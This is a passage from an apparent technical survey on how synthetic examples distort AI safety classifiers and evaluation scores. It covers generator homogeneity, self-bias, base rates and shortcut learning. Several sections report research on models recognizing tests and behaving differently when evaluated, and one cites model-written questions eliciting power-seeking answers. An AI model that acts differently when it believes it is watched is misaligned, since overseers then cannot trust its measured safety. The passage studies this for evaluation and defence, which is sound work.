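Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 runs, or 26%. In an additional experiment, steering one layer at a time instead of all of them beat prompting in 12 of 24 runs, which brings the total to 41 of 136, or 30%. All 24 additional runs tested unfaithfulness, the concept on which steering already worked best, so 26% is the fairer figure.

Data with higher success scores tended to train worse classifiers. The correlation between success and AUROC was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness in the main text, and −0.77 for hallucination and −0.79 for toxicity in the appendix. Stronger steering raised success but reduced coherence and diversity, and this damage probably outweighed the benefit, so the correlations don't mean that clearer examples of a harm are worse for training.

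Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the steering strength by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any of the three is low. With n-gram diversity included, this combined score's correlation with AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across concepts. Without diversity, the range was −0.05 to 0.38. The improvement was small, and for hallucination the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.31. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better on three of the concepts, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.88, but its correlation on sycophancy was −0.69. The argument for the combined score is that its correlation was positive on every concept.

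Each of these correlations rests on 28 runs, which are not fully independent because they come from four methods, each used at seven strengths. The study used only one type of classifier, and one model wrote all the training data. When the researchers added steered responses to the real examples instead of replacing them, the scores were all close to the score for real data alone, so the experiment doesn't show that steering improves a classifier that already has enough real examples.

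A sparse category might have more to gain, but the method as tested needs more data than such a category has. The invented developer has 20 violating examples, whereas Deshpande and colleagues used 128 to calculate each vector and another 100 for tuning. They cite earlier work in which a handful of examples was enough to steer a model, but they did not test whether steering with so few produces good training data.

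### Why several generators may agree

One remedy for a generator that repeats itself is to use several generators. *PolyGen* (2026) does this for synthetic images, rendering every caption with four different models. It argues that each image model covers only part of the range of real images and leaves its own artifacts, which a model trained on its output may learn as if they were meaningful.

How much variety is gained by using several generators depends on how much they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto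 for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring true diversity if their training overlaps.

Mixing examples from several models might reduce similarity only slightly. Suppose the average similarity is 0.82 within a model and 0.76 between models. In a large set with equal shares from four models, a quarter of all pairs come from the same model, so the average is 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.76, or about 0.78. Adding more such models can't bring the average below 0.76. Mixing also doesn't reduce the repetition of ideas the models share. If 80% of each model's fraud examples describe the same scam, 80% of the mixture's fraud examples will too.

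The strength of this evidence is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues gave no suitable baseline for their similarity scores. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request share a subject and a format, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues paired original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That share is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

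They also asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, one of the original requests, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Models clearly converge on a leading idea, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither group has a matched sample of human answers, so it is unclear whether models repeat the metaphor more than people would. The same doubt applies to harm data, since real abuse is also repetitive.

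Some evidence also suggests that models have distinct patterns. When Jiang and colleagues pooled 25 models' answers to a request and took the 50 most similar, those answers came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number would be about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer. A second generator is therefore probably worth using, particularly to dilute the quirks of the first, but it is much less likely to supply a kind of case that the first never writes, since both may have learned from similar data.

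### Prompting for more variety

Developers can vary the prompt itself. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) compared prompts that named only the category with prompts that also specified attributes such as length and style. Classifiers trained on data from the more detailed prompts did better, and the method matched the results of simple prompts at 5% of the querying cost. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a related method, style anchoring, which takes the attributes from existing prompts. Specifying attributes, like writing a long list of subcategories, adds only the variety that the developer thinks of.

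Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, and can specify that the answers should be unlikely ones. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. They also generated 1,000 math problems with each of several prompting methods and fine-tuned models on the results. Training on the homogeneous problems from direct prompting lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

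Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. A plain request for several problems at once raised accuracy to 34.3%, compared with 36.1% for the standard form of verbalized sampling. Human raters scored the diversity of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, giving direct prompting 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers. It covered 89.8% of the valid answers with the plain request, 84.3% with a similar prompt that also asked for probabilities, and 68.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A smaller model did slightly better with probabilities (89.8%) than without (88.6%). Developers should probably try the plain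 request first.

A higher diversity score does not always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet version raised one embedding-based measure of diversity from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change was not statistically significant. That count is also less reliable for the poet version, because the labeling model couldn't assign as many of the answers to an idea. For a safety classifier, fifty new wordings of one scam can still be useful because real scammers vary their wording too, but they do not help the classifier recognize a different scam.

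Another approach compares new examples with what the set already contains. *Gap Detection* (2026) directed generation toward gaps in the existing data and measured the result with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different items a set contains. Its scores exceeded those of undirected generation by 1.43 with GPT-4o-mini, 3.77 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.46 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. There were no repeated runs, so the differences between generators could be due to chance.

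Most of these gains come from poems, trivia and math. In a harm category, asking for unusual examples may also bring more refusals. New seeds are real cases, so they avoid the uncertainty about what the generator will add, but a sparse category has few of them.

### Effective sample size

Similar examples also make a test less precise. The effective sample size of a set of correlated examples is the number of independent examples that would give the same precision. Suppose a test has n examples, with m from each seed. Each result has variance σ² and is 1 if the classifier flags the example and 0 if it misses it. Any two results from the same seed have correlation ρ, and results from different seeds are independent.

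The variance of the average result is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ². Each example also shares its seed with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². So

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For independent examples the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

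effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the invented example, n is 1,000 and m is 50. If ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93, and the Wilson interval for 92% recall widens from 90–94% to about 85–96%. The effective sample size would be 1,000 if ρ were 0 and 20 if ρ were 1, since all the examples from a seed would then give the same result.

The correlation is between the classifier's results, not between the texts. Two messages can be very similar in meaning while the classifier catches one and misses the other. A ρ of 0.2 means that true recall varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The developer can estimate ρ by comparing recall across seeds, but 20 seeds give only a rough estimate, so the interval should be somewhat wider.

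Generating more examples from the same seeds soon adds little. With 10,000 examples from the 20 seeds, the effective sample size is 99, and it cannot exceed 20/0.2, or 100. Spreading the original 1,000 examples over 40 seeds would raise it to 172.

The formula also assumes that results from different seeds are independent, but all the examples share a generator and usually a prompt. If the generator makes every case too explicit, recall will be too high for all 20 seeds, and comparing the seeds will not reveal the error. Correcting for effective sample size widens the interval but does not remove bias, so the interval is still centered near 92% and still excludes the 60% that the classifier scored on real cases.

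## What synthetic test cases do to safety scores

Filling a sparse category with synthetic cases can distort a safety score in three ways. It can change the score itself, making the hypothetical classifier appear to catch 92% of harmful cases instead of 60%. It can change the ranking of systems, so that the worse of two classifiers scores higher. It can also change how much the category counts in an average, because a category with 1,000 cases has more weight than one with 20.

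### Level, ranking and weight

An error in level does not affect a ranking if it is the same for every system. Suppose classifiers A and B have true recalls r_A and r_B, and a synthetic test overstates them by b_A and b_B. The test then reports a difference of

(r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B).

Suppose classifier A's true recall is 5 points higher than classifier B's. If the test overstates both recalls by 32 points, A still leads by 5, but if it overstates A's by 24 points and B's by 32, B appears to lead by 3. A developer can therefore choose between the two classifiers if the test's errors are similar, even if they are large, but needs a small error to decide whether one classifier is good enough to release.

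Safety claims can be about ranking or level. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built, which is a claim about ranking. The company also uses evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and that decision depends on the level.

Synthetic cases can give a category the wrong weight in an overall score even when every case is realistic. Suppose the other 11 categories in the invented example have 500 real cases each, and the classifier catches 85% of those cases. Pooled recall weights each category by its number of cases, while the category average gives all categories equal weight.

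| Test set | Sparse category's share of cases | Pooled recall | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases only | 0.4% | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| With 1,000 synthetic cases as hard as real ones (60% recall) | 15.6% | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| With the actual 1,000 synthetic cases (92% recall) | 15.6% | 86.0% | 85.5% |

In the middle row, the weakest category's recall is right, but pooled recall drops by almost four points because that category now counts about 40 times as much. In the bottom row, the category's inflated recall more than offsets this drop, and pooled recall rises by only about one point, which few readers would question. The category average keeps the category's weight at one-twelfth, but it still includes one-twelfth of the error in that category's recall.

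The sparse category's weight can also decide which classifier scores higher overall. Suppose A is 1 point better than B in each of the 11 large categories and 10 points worse in the sparse one. A scores higher as long as the sparse category's weight is below one-eleventh, or about 9%. So A scores higher on the real cases, and B scores higher once the synthetic cases are added. Which result is right depends on how common and how serious the harm is, so the developer should choose the weight on that basis rather than let the number of synthetic cases determine it.

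Composite scores raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. An index of five evaluations can weight them equally, so that each counts for 20% of the score however many prompts it has, or pool the prompts, so that the evaluation with the most prompts has the most influence.

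### When one model writes, grades and takes the test

Developers sometimes use one model family to write the test cases and grade the answers, and then include a member of that family among the systems tested. The overlap can produce all three distortions.

A generator tends to produce cases it can interpret correctly, in wording it often uses. A safety classifier related to the generator may handle that wording better than its rivals do, which would affect the ranking. The two could be related because the classifier's developer built it on a model from the generator's family or trained it on the generator's output.

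A judge from the same model family as the tested model can miss that model's errors. Suppose both fail to detect that an innocent-sounding question is a request for help with fraud. The tested model answers it, and the judge marks the answer as safe. The safety score is then too high, and because the two models agree, the case isn't flagged.

A category's weight in a pooled score depends on how many examples the generator will produce for it. In the Polish project described earlier, a commercial service produced many sexual examples but blocked most self-harm requests. A pooled score on such output would mostly reflect the categories that were easy to generate.

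### Measuring self-bias

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or graded. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how much comes from writing the test and how much from grading it. Their main task was machine translation, so the results apply to safety tests only by analogy. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, three leading models of the time. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, such as Bemba to English, and all three models translated every text. The model that wrote the texts then graded the translations. For each text, the researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best.

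They defined self-bias as

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − the average of θ(i, o) over the other models o,

where θ(i, o) is model i's average rank on the test that model o wrote and graded. A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than the other models rank it. Claude, for example, had an average rank of 1.123 on its own test, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. The other two average 1.673, so Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

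The results below are averages over four translation directions, each from a language with little training data into English. In the last column, the models only wrote the texts, and the grading used an independent translation metric.

| Model | Rank on its own test | Average rank on the others' tests | Self-bias, writing and grading | Self-bias, writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.483 | −0.261 | −0.124 |
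| GPT-4.1 | 1.222 | 1.516 | −0.294 | −0.239 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.123 | 1.673 | −0.550 | −0.093 |

Each model came first on its own test, but the results for the other two models all fit a single order of Gemini, then GPT, then Claude. Gemini beat GPT on Claude's test, Gemini beat Claude on GPT's test, and GPT beat Claude on Gemini's test. If that order is right, Claude's and GPT's tests both ranked the wrong model first.

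All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they both wrote the test cases and did the grading than when they only wrote the test cases. Writing alone produced about four-fifths of the self-bias from doing both for GPT, but about a sixth for Claude, so an independent judge would have removed most of Claude's advantage and little of GPT's.

Measuring self-bias is difficult because a model may rank itself first and deserve to. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers can mistake higher quality for bias. Xu and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing different models' rankings of the same model. But those other models favor themselves too, which pushes down everyone else. Suppose three models are equally good, so that each deserves an average rank of 2, and there are no ties. If each judge improves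 its own rank by δ, the other two must each lose δ/2. The formula then gives

(2 − δ) − (2 + δ/2) = −1.5δ,

and a third of the measured bias comes from the other models' favoritism. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as relative self-preference and not as distance from the truth.

Their explanation is that models write in narrow, distinctive ways in languages they handle poorly. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Selecting the 50 most varied texts out of 200, rather than a random 50, only partly reduced the bias from writing, which went from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT and from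 −0.053 to +0.045 for Claude.

The explanation fits Gemini and Claude better than GPT. When the researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended chat requests, Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.005 and −0.180. GPT's hardly changed, at −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba. Self-bias may therefore be small for most English harm data. Sparse categories could be an exception, because a model may be as weak on a rare kind of abuse as it is in Bemba, but the researchers did not test that.

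Xu and colleagues also had the three models rank three open models on Bemba. One of the open models, Gemma 3, is made by Google, as is Gemini. Gemma's average rank was 1.125 on Gemini's test, 1.110 on GPT's and 1.160 on Claude's, so it had no visible advantage on the test from its own developer's model. However, Gemma was so far ahead of the other two open models that an advantage would have been hard to see.

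### Whether rankings survive when levels do not

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, are more optimistic about rankings. They studied search systems on 82 queries, of which 51 were real, 18 were written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older model. Both people and GPT-4 judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. Judging from the 5,740 scores, there were 35 systems, some using GPT models, some T5, some both and some neither.

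Scores were generally higher on synthetic queries and when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers used a regression to separate the effects on NDCG and MAP, two common measures of search quality that run from 0 to 1. Switching from human judges to GPT-4 raised a traditional system's NDCG by 0.207, with the other variables at their baseline. The increase was 0.018 larger for GPT-based systems, a difference that was not statistically significant. This supports the paper's conclusion that synthetic tests distort absolute scores more than relative ones.

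The results on MAP support it less well. Using GPT-4 as the judge raised the scores of traditional systems by 0.069 and those of GPT-based systems by a further 0.032, a significant difference. After adjustment for the other variables, GPT-based systems scored 0.051 below traditional ones with human judges and 0.019 below with GPT-4. GPT-4's judgments therefore removed more than half of the gap but did not reverse the order.

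The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the bias when the systems tested include the generator's own family. Rahmani and colleagues report that GPT-4-based systems did consistently better on GPT-4's queries or labels. The studies disagree about how much this matters, and much of that disagreement comes from their designs. Xu and colleagues convert all grades to ranks, which discards how high the grades were, so their results cannot show which distortion is larger. They also compare three systems that perform similarly, so a small advantage can decide which one ranks first.

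Rahmani and colleagues compare many systems of varying quality and measure the agreement between two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of systems is in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Thirty-five systems form 595 pairs, so if a test wrongly moves one system from fifth place to first, only four pairs change order and τ is still 1 − 2 × 4/595, or 0.987. The correlation can therefore be very high even when the top-ranked system is wrong. This matters to a developer choosing among a few leading classifiers, especially if one of them is related to the generator.

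### Evidence from safety tests

The closest evidence on safety classifiers comes from *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025). Existing moderators averaged a macro F1 of 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests written by a language model. On the researchers' merged collection of ten human-labeled datasets, OpenAI's moderator scored 0.77 and Llama Guard, an open classifier, scored 0.74.

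Not all of that gap is due to synthetic text. The ten datasets used different definitions, which the researchers reduced to "safe" and "unsafe", and some of the resulting labels look wrong. One post labeled unsafe reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". HateCheck, an earlier test made by people, is a better comparison because it also checks specific kinds of hate speech one by one. OpenAI's moderator scored 0.80 on it and Llama Guard 0.84. With HateCheck as the baseline, the average gap shrinks from about 16 points to 10.

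Machlovi and colleagues suspect that the moderators are overfitted to synthetic data, but both scored only 0.56 on OffensiveLang, another synthetic dataset they tested. OffensiveLang's text is offensive by implication, so GPT HateCheck may be easy because its hate is explicit rather than because it is synthetic. The ranking also differs between the human-made tests, since OpenAI's moderator leads on the merged collection and Llama Guard leads on HateCheck. A change of ranking between a real and a synthetic test is therefore not enough to show self-bias.

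*Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 audit on the Alignment Forum, compared human-written and model-written questions that were supposed to measure the same thing. It estimated that 45% of the safety benchmarks in one database contained model-written material. The audit covered 24,500 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic published in 2022, about a third written by people and the rest by models. The questions fall into 16 categories and ask a model about its own inclinations, such as whether it would accept more power.

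The share of answers showing the risky inclination differed between the human-written and model-written questions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so the synthetic questions made it look less safe. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The test compared repeated runs of the same questions, so it shows that the gaps were not due to randomness in the answers, but not how much they would change with new questions.

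The auditors then generated new questions with a more capable model. The gap fell to 2–3 points, but only after they extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about those, so much of the original gap probably came from differences in topic. A simple classifier could still tell the two sets apart about 70% of the time, down from 99%, so synthetic questions can evidently give nearly the same score as human-written ones even when they are recognizable.

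The human-written questions were not a reliable standard either. A judge model from a different family rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written questions, and the auditors found errors in both sets. They left the topic instructions out of their final datasets because the human questions did not cover every topic of interest. A gap between human and synthetic scores shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports another favorable result, finding no evidence of significant bias in safety benchmarks built by its automated method.

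### When a model recognizes the test

Synthetic cases can also change the behavior being tested, mainly in tests of how often a model responds harmfully. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, it may act more cautiously than it would with a real user, and the measured rate of harmful responses will be too low.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this. In Petri, an auditor model follows a short seed instruction to play the user and simulate the setting, while judge models score how the tested model behaves. Some clues that the model is being tested are part of the task, such as giving it unusual authority, but others are avoidable, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation. The developers rewrote the seeds to remove avoidable clues and added a classifier that sends unrealistic turns back to the auditor for rewriting.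 On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which the models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone cut it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

For most models, rates of misaligned behavior stayed about the same when the tests were more realistic. Perhaps recognizing the tests had little effect on behavior, or perhaps the models still recognized them without saying so. However, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that the temptations were now so subtle that some models missed them. Making a test more realistic can therefore change what it measures.

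The same document recommends comparing Petri scores between models instead of reading them as absolute rates. How often a behavior appears depends on how many seeds could provoke it, and that number is "largely arbitrary". The problem of level and weight therefore also applies to a test made entirely of generated conversations.

Better wording alone does not make a test convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, also from 2026, trained or prompted models to imitate real user prompts and gave one of these models to a Petri auditor as a tool. A judge model then compared a test with a real conversation and picked which was the test. With the tool, the judge mistook the test's opening prompt for the real one 47% of the time, up from 23% without it and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tool did not make whole conversations harder to identify as tests.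 The judge cited unrealistic user behavior less often (7% of the time instead of 21%), but it still cited conversations that unfolded too neatly and harmful subject matter.

Any harmful request might make a model suspect a test, even if a real person wrote it, which is a particular problem for safety tests. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often gave the harmful subject as a reason, but rarely the neat storyline. More natural storylines could help reduce suspicion that has other causes. The experiment covered only five scenarios, all about sycophancy, with ten conversations each.

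In some recent audits, models often recognize that they are being tested, but the effect on scores is unclear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from examining the models' internal activity as well as their text. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If an audit of 100 conversations found no harmful acts and awareness had shaped 43 of them, the model could in principle have acted harmfully in any number of those 43, from none to all, had it been unaware.

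Test recognition can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The models acted as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed the success rate substantially, and the correct objective and an incorrect one moved it in opposite directions.

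### When synthetic cases beat a few real ones

Despite these problems, a synthetic test can be more accurate than a small real one. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* for small subgroups in tables of data, such as older Black people in a census dataset. They trained a generative model on the whole real test set, used it to produce many more records for the subgroup, and tested a classifier on them. On average, the synthetic records gave more accurate estimates of performance on minority subgroups than the few real records did.

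The method seems to create information from nothing, but the generator learns from the other groups too. If income depends on education in much the same way for everyone, thousands of records from other groups help to produce realistic records for the small one. The estimate may be biased, but it varies less from sample to sample, and

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

In the invented example, if true recall is near 60%, an estimate from 20 real cases has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, or a standard error of 11 percentage points. The 1,000 synthetic cases carry about as much information as 93 independent ones, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The synthetic estimate is therefore more accurate if its bias is less than about 10.6 points. The two scores differ by 32 points, and given the uncertainty in the real score, the bias is probably at least 14 points, so the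 real cases give the more accurate estimate here. With 370 real cases, the real estimate would be more accurate even if the synthetic one had no bias.

It is unclear how far the argument extends to harmful text. Van Breugel and colleagues fitted their generator to the distribution of the real data, while a language model given 20 seed examples reproduces its usual patterns unless something corrects them. Census subgroups also share the same columns, but self-harm and financial fraud may have little in common that would help a generator write examples of either.

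To estimate the uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators from different random starting points, tested the classifier on the output of each, and based an interval on how much the results varied. A developer could do something similar with several language models, but the interval would be too narrow if the models all made the same mistake.

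## What synthetic examples do to the classifiers trained on them

If the developer in the invented example uses the 1,000 synthetic cases for training rather than testing, the sparse category has 1,020 harmful examples, 98% of them from one generator, while the safe examples are all real. A classifier could sort this data almost perfectly by recognizing the generator's style. It would also overestimate how common the category is, because the developer chose the number of examples. If the generated cases are more explicit than real ones, the classifier may also misplace the boundary between harmful and safe text.

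### Generator style as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the harm. For example, a classifier might learn only to flag text in the generator's style. On a held-out part of the same data, it could catch 98% of the harmful cases with no false alarms. On real traffic, it would miss every harmful message that a person wrote and flag harmless ones that someone polished with the generator.

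Training favors the shortcut of recognizing the synthetic examples by their style, because the style is consistent while the harm varies. Once the classifier has learned the style, only the 20 real cases still produce errors for training to correct.

People and software can both pick up a generator's style. In *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024), two experienced annotators judged whether a person or a language model had written each of 500 posts. They were right 88% of the time, although answering "model" every time would have scored 75%. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained to spot machine-written text do very well on the kinds of text they were trained on and much worse on others. The style that a safety classifier learns from synthetic examples is therefore probably specific to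 the model that generated them.

Classifiers can also use phrasing as a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes scored above 98% on test examples from the datasets they were trained on. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about making bread. The probes labeled only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions as safe. On two of the datasets, GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions into different sentence patterns, and the probes then got 83% to 100% right. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. GPT-4o's style alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o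 wrote both versions.

Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the same data. A developer can train one as a simple check. If it separates the synthetic harmful examples from the real safe ones, another classifier can also do well on that data without learning anything about the harm.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

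In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher pools the data, splits it into parts, and tests on each part after training on the others. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, so shortcuts the classifier learns from a dataset still work when it is tested. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared cross-validation with testing on unseen datasets, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, harmless text, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUROC fell by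 0.080 to 0.165.

Some of that drop could come from the calculation. AUC needs both classes, and many of the datasets contain only one, so Fomin pooled scores from classifiers that were trained on different data and may score on different scales. But accuracy on six individual datasets with official test sets was also 1 to 25 points lower when the dataset was missing from training. The classifier caught only 43% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when it had not trained on that collection. The result closest to a category with no real training examples comes from leaving out both collections of direct harmful requests at once. Recall on them was 45%, compared with 71% when Fomin left out one at a time.

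To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If w is a feature's weight with all the data and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, then

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning it lost more than half its weight when one dataset was removed. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. Other cutoffs gave figures from 14% to 56%. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

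The gap also doesn't measure the damage from synthetic text, since the datasets differ in many other ways. One consists of emails from the company Enron, for example, and another of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. But their structure is similar to that of the invented example. After Fomin merged two of the datasets, 17 remained, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. For those 11, a classifier could infer the label by recognizing the dataset, just as it could by recognizing the generator in a category filled with synthetic examples. Single-class datasets are only part of the problem, however, because the average accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes.

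*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that one guard model's accuracy dropped from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. Overfitting is only one possible explanation, because the new prompts also used different kinds of attack and another model lost only 6.5 points.

### False base rates

Adding synthetic cases also changes the share of harmful examples in the training data, known as the base rate. A classifier trained to estimate probabilities learns this share along with everything else. Let p be the real probability that a text x is harmful, and let π be the real share of harmful texts. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm as

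p / (1 − p) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | safe)] × π / (1 − π).

The classifier's score s follows the same equation with the training share π′ in place of π. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the bracket, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of s + log[π / (1 − π)] − log[π′ / (1 − π′)].

Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only one real text in 1,000 is. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. The correction multiplies those odds by 1/999, which gives about 0.009, so about nine in every 1,000 real texts with that score are harmful. A text would need a score of 0.999 to be as likely harmful as safe.

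The correction shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount, so it changes which threshold makes sense but not the ranking of texts or the AUC. If missing a harmful text is as bad as 100 false alarms, the developer should flag any text whose real probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. This corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.91. An uncorrected threshold of 0.5 would be far too low, since at that score there are 999 safe texts for every harmful one.

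Base rates also affect which category the classifier chooses. Increasing a sparse category from 20 examples to 1,020 multiplies its odds against every other category by 51. If the original counts reflected real frequencies, a text that is ten times as likely to belong to another category will score as about five times as likely to belong to the sparse one.

The developer needs a good estimate of π for this correction, because an estimate that is twice the true value also doubles the corrected odds. The derivation also assumes that synthetic harmful texts resemble real ones, since otherwise the brackets do not cancel. A classifier that relies on generator style gives different scores to real and synthetic versions of the same harm, and adding a constant to both scores doesn't remove the difference.

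Older ways of enlarging a small class have caused similar problems. Oversampling repeats the class's examples, while SMOTE creates new ones by interpolating between an example and one of its nearest neighbors. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested both in 2022 on logistic regression models of clinical risk. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found both methods could badly damage calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) without improving the ranking of patients. Adjusting the threshold could often give comparable results. Text classifiers are more complex than these models, but they have the same base-rate problem.

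### A shifted boundary

Even with the right base rate, synthetic examples can put the boundary between harmful and safe in the wrong place. If the examples are all explicit, the classifier may treat indirect requests as safe. If some are harmless texts labeled harmful, it will raise more false alarms. These errors differ from text to text, so shifting every score by the same amount won't correct them.

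Lyu and colleagues propose correcting the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a classifier that gives a text the harm score f, the usual loss is −ln f if the text is harmful and −ln(1 − f) if it is safe. The developer would like to know Δ₁, the average loss on real harmful cases minus the average loss on synthetic ones, but 20 real cases give only a rough estimate. Lyu and colleagues instead measure the equivalent difference on the class with plenty of data:

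1. Set aside a small group of real safe texts, about as many as there are real harmful ones.
2. Use this group to generate synthetic safe texts by the same method as the harmful ones.
3. Calculate Δ₀, the average loss on the remaining real safe texts minus the average loss on the synthetic safe texts.
4. Add Δ₀ to the average loss on the synthetic harmful examples.

With n real examples and m synthetic harmful ones, the corrected loss is

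[total loss on real examples + m × (average loss on synthetic harmful examples + Δ₀)] / (n + m).
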